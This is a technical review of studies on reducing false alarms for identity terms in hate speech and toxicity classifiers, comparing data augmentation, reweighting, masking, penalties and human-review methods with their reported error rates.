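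The false positive rate of Reichert and colleagues' best classifier nevertheless rose from 3% to 11% on comments that mention an identity, and from 1% to 6% on other comments. The ratio between the two rates shrank, which they interpret as a reduction in bias, but people who wrote about their identity would have had more of their harmless comments removed than before.

The change in class balance is the likely cause. About 8% of the original comments were toxic, but half of the new training set was, and the threshold stayed at 0.5. Dixon and colleagues had instead matched the toxic share of comments containing each term to the dataset's natural share. A higher threshold might have prevented much of the damage, so a trial that changes the class balance should also compare classifiers at thresholds that catch the same share of toxic text.

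The paraphrases also covered too few situations. Of 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity, the new classifier flagged 6.9% and Perspective flagged 10.3%. Reichert and colleagues assumed that all these tweets were harmless. Many of the new classifier's errors involved identities that were rarer in its training data. For example, it flagged greetings for Ramadan and a tweet about the Transgender Day of Visibility.

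### Contrastive benign examples from a language model

A modern text generator can write harmless posts about any group in the style of a given platform. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula and Tonelli therefore propose generating both hateful and non-hateful examples about specific groups, so that a group's name no longer separates the two classes. They describe this as something they "ideally aim" to achieve, not as a result.

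Their comparison of prompts with and without a named identity tests whether naming one improves detection. It doesn't test whether benign identity mentions reduce false alarms, because both versions of the training data probably contained many such mentions. Almost every post in the gold data concerns some identity group, so a generator that imitates this data will produce harmless posts about groups even when the prompt doesn't specifically request them.

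The prompts also included the identity for both toxic and harmless examples, which could add toxic mentions as quickly as harmless ones. They specified the identity only as a broad category, such as gender, so a generator could write hateful posts about women and harmless posts about men, which would make "women" a stronger sign of hate.

The amount of data varied too. With one fine-tuned generator, about 500 hateful texts passed the filter when the prompt named an identity, compared with 15,000 when it did not. This gap could account for any difference between the resulting classifiers.

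A better experiment would vary only whether the benign posts mention the group. The table shows this design for the worked example from the theory section. Both generated versions contain the same 1,000 synthetic toxic posts. Each also has 1,000 synthetic benign posts from the same generator, matched in length and style, but the benign posts mention the group in only one version.

| Training data | Toxic posts with the term | Benign posts with the term | Ratio |
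|---|---|---|---|
| Gold data alone | 40 | 10 | 4:1 |
| Three copies of each gold post | 120 | 30 | 4:1 |
| Synthetic data, benign posts mention the group | 160 | 130 | 1.2:1 |
| Synthetic data, benign posts don't mention it | 160 | 10 | 16:1 |

The first two rows are needed because comparing only the last two would exaggerate the benefit. Leaving out the benign mentions makes the link four times as strong as in the gold data, so the version with them could look good without improving on the gold data. A further version could replace the 120 synthetic benign mentions with posts written by people, to test whether generated mentions work as well as real ones.

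People rather than a filter should check the labels, because a filter trained on the gold data could remove more posts from one version than from the other. The main result should be the false positive rate on harmless texts containing each identity term. Researchers would also need to measure the share of hateful texts the classifier misses and its false positive rate on texts that mention no group, to tell whether it had simply become more lenient.

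Testing on roughly 200 different harmless texts per term would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 20% to 10%. HateCheck has only 45 neutral and positive statements per group, so the test set would need additional texts. ToxiGen and PersonaHate contain harmless texts about many groups, which could be used for training.

### Swapping the identity term

Counterfactual data augmentation creates new examples from existing posts. In its simplest form, a program copies each post, replaces the identity term with another and keeps the label. This makes the terms' associations with toxicity more alike, but doesn't necessarily remove them. Suppose "gay" appears in 40 toxic and 10 benign posts, and "straight" in 2 toxic and 18 benign ones. After a swapped copy of every post is added, each term appears in 42 toxic and 28 benign posts. "Gay" is now a weaker sign of toxicity,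 but "straight", which used to be a sign of harmless text, has become a sign of toxic text.

In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) tested how much the list of swaps matters. They began with ten pairs of terms, such as "man" and "woman", and used word vectors to find more pairs that occur in similar contexts. For every training post, they added one copy with replaced terms, one with terms swapped in both directions and one with a placeholder in place of some terms. They trained a neural network on the Kaggle comments and on posts from Stormfront.

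The table shows the counterfactual gap (the mean change in score after swapping identity terms). The error rates follow from the published accuracy for each class.

| Dataset | Training data | Gap | Harmless texts flagged | Toxic or hateful texts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Original | 0.0084 | 7.4% | 82.7% | 0.959 |
| Kaggle | Ten pairs | 0.0086 | 9.5% | 87.1% | 0.958 |
| Kaggle | Expanded list | 0.0045 | 8.6% | 85.2% | 0.957 |
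| Stormfront | Original | 0.0671 | 33.5% | 83.7% | 0.828 |
| Stormfront | Ten pairs | 0.0573 | 25.9% | 76.6% | 0.816 |
| Stormfront | Expanded list | 0.0310 | 34.3% | 80.8% | 0.806 |

On the Kaggle comments, augmentation with ten pairs left the gap unchanged, while augmentation with the expanded list almost halved it. All classifiers were tested on the expanded list, so the test for the one trained on ten pairs included many terms that had not been swapped in its training posts. Its training on those ten pairs hardly carried over to the others.

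With the expanded list, the classifiers treated different terms more alike but flagged slightly more harmless posts in both datasets. The false-alarm rates cover all harmless posts, not only those that mention a group, so they don't show whether the classifiers flagged the ones that do more often.

Some of the automatically found pairs were poor substitutes. The list matched "boy" with "person" and "black" with "American". Such a swap can turn an attack on a group into a complaint about no one in particular, but the copy keeps its toxic label.

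Klu and Sethi also swapped each identity term for five terms as different from it as possible, and tried to exclude comments whose toxicity depended on the group. In their chart, this gave the highest and most even AUC of the methods they compared. They tested on template sentences, where a swap rarely breaks the meaning.

### The Dutch trial

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compared group-term swaps made by a language model with swaps made by simpler methods. They selected 2,649 Dutch social media posts containing at least one of 85 group terms and created swapped copies in four ways. In the first two, a language model either chose the new group itself or picked it from the list. The third method tried every term and kept the sentences that GPT-2 rated at least as probable as the original. The fourth used a dictionary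 that matched nouns with nouns and adjectives with adjectives.

They trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and tested it on 34 short templates, such as "hug [group]" and "destroy [group]", filling each one with every term in turn. The gap here is based on the predicted label instead of the score. The last two columns show how many real posts in two of the dataset's four categories the classifier labelled correctly.

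| Training data | Swapped posts | Gap, non-toxic templates | Gap, toxic templates | Appropriate posts | Offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | – | 0.36 | 0.11 | 72% | 91% |
| Language model, free choice | 15,175 | 0.011 | 0.26 | 83% | 81% |
| Language model, fixed list | 21,562 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-2 probability | 49,104 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 83% | 81% |
| Dictionary | 20,393 | 0.003 | 0.28 | 84% | 80% |

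The gap almost disappeared on non-toxic sentences but roughly doubled or tripled on toxic ones, where it rose for every kind of identity except skin colour. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic swaps added noise or new biases.

A more lenient classifier would explain both changes. If a classifier flags a share p of the versions of a sentence, two randomly chosen versions get different labels with probability

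2p (1 − p)

If a classifier flags 94% of the versions of a toxic sentence, the gap is 0.11, and if it flags 83%, the gap is 0.28. A classifier that misses more hate can therefore have a larger gap on toxic text, even as its gap on harmless text falls towards zero because it flags almost no harmless text. The results on real posts fit this explanation, since all four classifiers accepted more appropriate posts and missed more offensive ones. The extra misses were spread unevenly across groups, so some groups lost more protection than others.

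Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the larger training sets may explain part of the improvement. They ran no control with the same number of repeated posts, so the effect of the swaps themselves remains uncertain.

Many swaps went wrong. In Dutch, to "make someone black" means to discredit them, and a language model changed it to "make someone white", which means nothing. Another swap turned "coming out as female" into "coming out as young". When a language model could choose freely, its sentences were usually more natural, but it once treated the colours of a football club as a social group and replaced them with levels of education.

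The trial gives little reason to prefer the simpler methods to the language model's swaps. The published F1 scores for the individual categories average between 0.61 and 0.63 for all four methods. The paper's summary table gives an F1 of 0.61 for the language model's swaps and 0.79 for the other two methods, but it seems to mix two ways of averaging.

### Editing out the hate

The other kind of counterfactual pair changes the label. An editor makes the smallest change that turns a hateful post into a harmless one, or the reverse. This seems to target the shortcut directly. In the worked example, adding harmless versions of all 40 toxic posts that keep the term would bring the counts to 40 toxic and 50 benign.

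In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on counterfactually augmented data reduces false alarms on harmless text with identity terms. They used pairs of original and edited posts. People had made the edits, so no language model could have caused the results. For hate speech, editors had made hateful posts harmless and harmless posts hateful, and edited posts made up about half of the training data. For sexism, editors had only made sexist posts harmless, and edited posts made up a quarter of the training data.

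The tests were HateCheck and a set of real tweets with identity terms. For sexism, the researchers used the HateCheck sentences about women. Each cell gives the result with the original data alone, then with edited posts.

| Task | Classifier | Test | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful or sexist texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | BERT | Tweets | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Hate speech | Logistic regression | Tweets | 12% → 31% | 93% → 53% |
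| Sexism | BERT | Tweets | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Sexism | Logistic regression | Tweets | 19% → 29% | 71% → 56% |
| Hate speech | BERT | HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |
| Hate speech | Logistic regression | HateCheck | 45% → 50% | 47% → 28% |
| Sexism | BERT | HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Sexism | Logistic regression | HateCheck | 32% → 60% | 65% → 32% |

False alarms rose in seven of the eight comparisons, although macro-F1 improved in all eight. The classifiers also missed less hate, so part of the rise may reflect a greater tendency to flag any text. Sen and colleagues did not report false alarms on posts without identity terms, a measure that would have helped to separate this tendency from over-reliance on those terms.

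After training on edited posts, BERT stopped flagging HateCheck sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims." More than half of the hate speech edits had changed emotional words, so the training data resembled HateCheck's pairs of loving and hating sentences. On real tweets, the same classifier flagged more harmless text than before, although a trial that used only HateCheck would have suggested that it flagged less.

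The type of edit also mattered. Editors sometimes made a post harmless by changing or deleting only the group's name. If they delete the name from all 40 toxic posts in the worked example, the training set gains 40 benign posts but no benign mentions of the group. The name is then the only difference between the toxic and benign versions of each post, so training strongly pushes a classifier to rely on it.

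Sen and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which 20% of the posts were edited. For both hate speech and sexism, BERT made the most false alarms on HateCheck when all the edits had changed identity or gender words. Mixing these edits equally with others, such as adding a negation, reduced false alarms without lowering F1 for hate speech. Contrastive benign examples should therefore keep the group's name, and counting the names before and after editing would show whether they do.

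### Edits by language models

Human editing is slow and expensive. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with those made by ChatGPT, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to write counterfactuals. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data and tested it on datasets from other sources. Human edits gave the best average macro-F1 for hate speech, and a mixture of human and automatic edits gave the best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to human edits.

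Automatic edits often failed to change the label. Two of the researchers read 600 edits without seeing the originals and found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had the wrong label. ChatGPT did best, with error rates of 14% for sexism and 42% for hate speech. Judging by these figures, about four in five edits by the other two models were wrong. For example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype.

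The effect of a failed edit on false alarms depends on the direction of the edit. If a model fails to remove the hate from a post, the training set gains a hateful text labelled harmless. This weakens the link between the group's name and the hateful label, but the classifier may then miss more real hate. If a model fails to make a harmless post hateful, the training set may gain a harmless mention of the group labelled hateful, which strengthens the link. Sen and colleagues do not give separate error rates for the two directions in hate speech. For sexism, they used only edits meant to be harmless, so the mistakes were sexist texts labelled harmless.

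Even edits that correctly turn hate speech into harmless text can be too easy for a classifier to tell from the originals. ChatGPT changed an average of 14.5 words or word parts in each hate speech post, more than twice as many as human editors. It rewrote "I do not like female engineering teachers" as "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers." A classifier could recognise the second sentence as harmless by its stiff, neutral tone and still flag an angry post by a woman who has faced such prejudice. Useful harmless examples would include complaints about discrimination, quotations of abuse and ordinary arguments that contain both hostile words and a group's name.

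Sen and colleagues measured how much each text helped a classifier predict its label, and found that ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier to learn than human ones. Edits meant to be hateful were also easier to learn when the editor had added an identity word. They warn that this could increase false alarms on harmless mentions. Their main results are macro-F1 scores, which don't show false alarms separately, so the size of any increase is unknown.

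They recommend that people check the labels of automatic edits. Filtering the edits with a classifier would be cheaper but could discard the most useful examples. A classifier that relies too heavily on the word "Muslims" will reject a harmless edit that keeps the word and accept one that deletes it, so the remaining pairs would have the same flaw as pairs made by editing the identity term. Hiding identity terms from the filter might reduce this problem, since Ramponi and Tonelli's classifiers wrongly flagged fewer texts after training on masked posts. People would still need to check a sample of the edits it rejects.

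## Trials of changing the training method

A developer can also keep the training examples and change how the classifier learns from them. This avoids the mislabelled and meaningless sentences that swapping and editing can produce, but it adds no new information about how people mention a group harmlessly.

### Weighting the examples

Instance weighting makes rare combinations of term and label count for more. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, multiply each example's loss by

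w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Here z is the identity information in the text, and P(y | z) is the share of texts with that information that have the label y. Q(y) is the label's target share, which they set to the label's share of the whole dataset. In the worked example from the theory section, half of all posts are toxic, and the term occurs in 40 toxic and 10 benign posts. Each of those toxic posts gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and each of the benign ones gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so each group counts as 25 posts.

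Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss with these weights equals, on average, the loss on data in which identity and label are independent. The proof assumes that the skew depends only on the identity and the label. Real datasets often violate this assumption. In the Waseem dataset, which they used in one test, a few accounts and topics dominate the sexist tweets.

They also repeated the Wikipedia experiment of Dixon and colleagues with the same network. Weighting lowered FPED by 35%, compared with 29% for the added Wikipedia articles, and AUC on real comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.956. On Civil Comments, weighting lowered the false positive rate on template sentences from 3.5% to 0.1%. The false negative rate also fell, from 6.8% to 6.1%, so the classifier did not reduce false positives by missing more toxic sentences.

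Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tried the method on other data in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, and it did much worse. They used an English and an Italian misogyny dataset, and a set of English tweets with hate against various groups. Half of their template sentences were hateful. On the templates for the Italian data and the tweets, the weighted classifier's F1 scores matched those of a classifier that flags every sentence. Its BPSN AUC was close to plain BERT's in both cases, so the decision threshold was probably a large part of the problem.

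### Hiding identity terms and the words around them

The simplest way to stop a classifier from using identity terms is to hide them. Garg and colleagues replaced them all with one placeholder, so sentences that differ only in the identity term get the same score, but that score can still be high. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag both.

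Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, deleted 25 identity terms from the Gab posts used to train and test a BERT classifier. They also tested it on 12,500 New York Times texts that had originally contained the terms and that they assumed were not hateful. With the terms deleted, the classifier flagged 10% of these texts instead of 22%, but it also caught fewer of the hateful Gab posts, 60% instead of 67%.

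Hiding the terms may also fail because other words give the group away. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don’t Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, suggest that this is a particular problem for pre-trained models such as BERT, which have already learned which words tend to accompany "gay". Their word dropout method finds such words with a normalised form of PMI, here between a word w and an identity term a:

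nPMI(w, a) = PMI(w, a) / [ −log p(w, a) ]

The normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI) of a word and an identity term is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never do. Before training, the method masks the identity terms and every word whose nPMI with any of them reaches a chosen threshold. The table shows false positive rates for BERT trained on the Wikipedia comments, averaged over identity terms.

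| Words masked in training | Template sentences | Real comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Identity terms | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Random 30% of words | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Identity terms and associated words | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Without masking, BERT flagged nearly every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual". Word dropout lowered the share flagged to about 30% for "homosexual". For "gay", the paper's text gives 38%, but a figure caption gives about 18%. The lower figure fits better with the reported accuracy of 83% on sentences containing "gay", because half of those sentences are toxic, and a classifier that flagged 38% of the harmless ones could not exceed 81% accuracy.

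An accuracy of 83% and a false positive rate of 18% also imply that the classifier missed about one in six toxic sentences about gay people. This may be because the words associated with "gay" include "die" and "sucks", which can be evidence of abuse, as well as "lesbian" and "sexuality". On real comments, average accuracy across groups fell from 90.7% to 89.8% even though false alarms became rarer, so the classifier must have missed more toxic comments too.

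Ramponi and Tonelli, by contrast, reduced false positives on all four platforms they studied by masking identity words alone. Their word list and datasets were different, so the effect of masking in one dataset doesn't reliably predict its effect in another.

### Penalising reliance on identity terms

Instead of hiding a term, Kennedy and colleagues penalise the classifier for giving it too much importance. They measure the importance of a word w as

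φ(w) = mean of [ s(x) − s(x without w) ]

where s is the classifier's raw score for hate minus its raw score for no hate. A language model first replaces the neighbouring words with various alternatives, so φ reflects the word's effect apart from its original context. Training then minimises

loss = usual loss + α Σ φ(w)²

where the sum runs over the listed identity terms in each post and α sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier can still use "Muslims" in combination with hostile words, but pays a price if the name alone raises the score.

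| Training method | Hateful Gab posts caught | Precision on Gab | News texts flagged, trained on Gab | News texts flagged, trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 67% | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Identity terms deleted | 60% | 68% | 10% | 8% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69% | 70% | 17% | 6% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 69% | 64% | 10% | 5% |

With the stronger penalty, the classifier trained on Gab made as few errors on news as it did after deletion, and still caught as much hate as plain BERT. But its lower precision implies that it flagged about 12% of harmless Gab posts, up from 9%. It may have come to rely on other doubtful clues. Training with the penalty moved "muslim" down 1,855 places in the ranking of important words and moved "poisoned" and "infection" up, but it also moved "stayed" and "ought" up.

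Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, only partly confirmed the results. On Gab, the weaker penalty again improved both measures, reducing the share of news texts flagged from 30% to 25% and raising the share of hate caught from 58% to 66%. After training on Stormfront, the stronger penalty increased the share of news texts flagged from 8% to 9%. The original improvement on Stormfront, about three percentage points, was smaller than the variation between runs of plain BERT.

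The penalty's effect also depends on the list of terms. On the English misogyny data, Attanasio and colleagues found that the penalty raised BPSN AUC on template sentences from 0.67 to 0.77, but left it at 0.67 when the list lacked some identity terms. Even with the full list, F1 for misogynistic texts in the real test set fell from 70 to 60.

Attanasio and colleagues therefore designed a penalty that needs no list. In BERT, each word's representation draws on the other words in the sentence, and attention weights determine how much each one contributes. The spread of word i's attention is its entropy,

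H_i = −Σ a_ij log a_ij

where a_ij is the attention that word i gives to word j. Entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one word, and log 10 = 2.30 if it is spread equally over ten. Training rewards a high average entropy in every layer, to push the classifier to read each word in a wider context.

BPSN AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.75 on the English misogyny templates and from 0.67 to 0.71 on the templates for the tweets. On the Italian templates it rose from 0.48 to 0.49, still no better than chance. The published F1 scores imply that these gains in ranking did not lower the false positive rate at the threshold. That rate was about 56% before and 57% after on the English misogyny templates, and it rose from roughly 26% to 93% on the templates for the tweets. The tweet classifier was trained on data in which 88% of examples were hateful.

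### Counterfactual logit pairing

Garg and colleagues penalise unequal scores directly. During training, they pair each comment x with a version x′ in which other identity terms replace the original ones, and minimise

loss = usual loss + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where g is the logit, the score before conversion to a probability. Scores of 0.98 for "gay" and 0.02 for "straight" correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair adds 7.8λ to the loss. Unlike swapped copies added to the training data, which only give the two versions the same label, the penalty pushes their scores together.

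On harmless forum comments, the counterfactual gap for the 35 terms used in training fell from 0.140 to 0.007 with λ = 1 and to 0.002 with λ = 5. Adding swapped copies reduced it only to 0.127. AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. With λ = 5, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" received the same low score, 0.14.

The benefit hardly extended to terms left out of training, for which the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. The classifier also missed more toxic comments. Garg and colleagues looked at 83 toxic comments that contained identity terms and that only the original classifier had caught, and judged 27 to be abusive partly because of the group they named. Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments did not solve the problem, because the classifier still learned nearly interchangeable representations of the terms and treated them alike in toxic comments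 too.

Google has included the method in a software library for TensorFlow, its machine-learning platform. The library's tutorial deletes 50 gender-related words instead of swapping them. Training with the method reduced the share of comments whose classification changed when these words were deleted, from about 13% to 1.3% for comments about women and from 14% to 1.4% for comments about men. The tutorial does not apply the method to comments about transgender people because there were too few of them. It also warns developers to leave pejorative terms off the list of words to delete, since those terms should affect the score.

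### Automated debiasing and relabelling

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested debiasing methods that had worked on other language tasks. They trained RoBERTa using 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset. One method trains it together with a simple model that uses only words from a list. The simple model already accounts for what those words predict, which encourages RoBERTa to use other evidence. The other methods keep a third of the training examples. AFLite discards examples that simple classifiers easily get right, and data maps sort examples into easy, ambiguous and hard by how the model's confidence in the correct label changes during training.

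Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, responded by testing another method on the same data. One network selects words from each tweet, and two others predict the tweet's label from them. One of the two also receives information about whether the tweet contains a neutral identity term, a slur, a swear word or none of these. If this information improves its predictions, the selected words relate to the label differently in different kinds of tweet, and a penalty pushes the first network to select other words.

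The table shows results from both papers. Zhou and colleagues used a larger version of RoBERTa, so each method should be compared with the baseline from its own paper.

| Paper | Training method | Harmless tweets with neutral identity terms flagged | F1, tweets with these terms | F1, all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | All data | 10.2% | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Zhou | With simple model, swear words | 14.0% | 87.0 | 85.6 |
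| Zhou | With simple model, all listed words | 11.2% | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| Zhou | Random third | 9.3% | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| Zhou | AFLite third | 11.3% | 90.2 | 91.9 |
| Zhou | Ambiguous third | 7.4% | 89.2 | 92.5 |
| Zhou | Hard third | 6.3% | 89.5 | 92.6 |
| Zhou | Easy third | 5.9% | 86.8 | 91.9 |
| Chuang | All data | 8.4% | 90.1 | 91.7 |
| Chuang | Listed words deleted | 18.3% | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| Chuang | Selected evidence | 3.4% | 85.5 | 91.0 |

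Zhou and colleagues concluded that automated debiasing has limited value, partly because no method worked well for all three of identity terms, slurs and swear words. For neutral identity terms alone, training on the hard third looks more useful than this conclusion implies, because it cut false alarms by more than a third while barely lowering F1. However, only 602 test tweets contained such a term, and these terms were only weakly correlated with the toxic label in the full training data (0.04).

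This correlation also predicted the errors poorly. It rose to 0.08 in the easy third and fell to 0.01 in the hard third, yet the classifier trained on the easy third flagged the fewest harmless tweets with identity terms. However, its lower F1 means that it also missed more toxic tweets.

The method of Chuang and colleagues had a similar drawback. Its F1 on tweets with identity terms fell by 4.6 points despite fewer false positives, so it must have missed a larger number of toxic tweets. They also picked a saved version of their classifier for testing because it had a low false positive rate, and they describe this step only for their own method. The comparison with the baseline may therefore be biased in their method's favor.

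Zhou and colleagues found relabelling more promising, but they tested it on dialect, not identity terms. They used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in African American English that had been labelled toxic into a variety of English that white Americans commonly use. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to match. They relabelled 954 of 8,260 tweets this way, and agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. The false positive rate on tweets in African American English fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, lower than with any other method they tried.

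The same procedure would not work for identity terms because it requires both versions of a tweet to deserve the same label, and Zhou and colleagues point out that changing the group named in a tweet can change its meaning. Human reviewers could still relabel harmless posts that annotators had marked as toxic because they named a group, but that would be a different experiment.

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2022), in *Utilizing Subjectivity Level to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxic Comments Classification*, object that Zhou and colleagues used only one dataset and did not test Kennedy and colleagues' penalty. They also criticise methods that suppress identity terms, because "women cannot drive" is sexist but "children cannot drive" is not. When a comment contains an identity term, their classifier also receives a measure of how subjective the comment is. It outperformed BERT on four datasets,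 mainly because it made fewer false positives. Subjectivity is an imperfect sign of toxicity, though, since people also express personal feelings when they write warmly about their own identity.

### Confidence and human review

A platform can also let a classifier decide the clear cases and send uncertain ones to human moderators. This works only if the classifier tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) tested this with DistilBERT on 200,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. It compared plain training with reweighting, which gives more weight to rare combinations of identity and label, and with Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which keeps increasing the weight of the combinations with the highest loss.

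Surana also measured calibration, or how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated classifier is 90% confident in each of 100 decisions, about 90 should be right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, so 0 is ideal.

| Measure | Plain training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
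|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, Muslims | 0.823 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| BNSP AUC, women | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.926 |
| ECE, comments naming no group | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| ECE, gay and lesbian people | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.114 |

Both alternatives made harmless comments about a group less likely to outrank toxic comments about other things. But toxic comments about a group then ranked below harmless comments about other things more often, as the BNSP figures for women show. Reweighting also made the classifier's confidence less reliable for comments about gay and lesbian people. It gave 4.3% of the harmless ones a toxicity score above 0.99, while plain training gave none of them a score that high. That is at most five comments, but many platforms would automatically remove comments with such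 high scores.

Surana simulated human review by setting aside the model's least confident predictions. With plain training, setting aside the least confident 20% lowered the overall error rate from 5.4% to 1.3%. It also nearly eliminated the gap in error rate between comments that mention Muslims and comments that name no group, which had been 9.3 percentage points. For comments that mention white people, some of which condemn racism, the gap fell only from 19.9 to 13.5 points. The model made many of these errors with high confidence, so those comments would never reach a moderator. With Group DRO, the overall error rate rose as more cases went to review, because confidence no longer indicated which predictions were right.

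The plain classifier also transferred badly, with its AUC falling from 0.940 on Civil Comments to 0.564 on HateXplain. Part of the drop may come from the labels. Surana counted only hate speech as positive in HateXplain, so flagging a merely offensive post as toxic counted as an error. Surana did not test the other two training methods on HateXplain, so it is unknown whether their gains carry over.

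### Classifiers trained with synthetic data

None of the studies reviewed here tested these training methods on a classifier trained with synthetic data, where the results could differ.

Generated text can hide the skew that instance weighting is meant to correct. In case (c) of the theoretical example, an even-handed generator brings the counts to 160 toxic and 130 benign posts with the term. The weights are then 0.91 and 1.12, which are close to 1, so weighting has little effect. Among the human-written posts, the weighted ratio of toxic to benign is still more than 3:1, which matters if the classifier treats human-written and generated text differently. Computing the weights separately for each kind of text would avoid this problem.

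Wrong labels are another risk. Casula and colleagues found that paraphrasing often leaves harmless text with a hateful label. Such examples are hard to learn, so Group DRO could give more weight to the groups that contain them, and selecting the hardest third of the data could increase their share of the training set.

If a generator replaces slurs with neutral names, penalties on identity terms could also make a classifier miss more abuse, because it would learn to discount names that may be part of the little evidence of hate left. Word lists would not cover new clues that the generator introduces, such as "respectful" in Llama's paraphrases.

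Generated text might also improve some of these methods. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) uses a language model to rewrite a comment so that it is no longer about a given group. One rewritten comment mentions yarmulkes, a change that swapping group names could not produce. The paper uses pairs of original and rewritten comments to find false positives in toxicity classifiers, but the pairs could also be used for training with counterfactual logit pairing, which would then depend less on word lists.

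Researchers could test any of these methods in the usual comparison of gold data, oversampling and generated text by training each classifier with and without the method.
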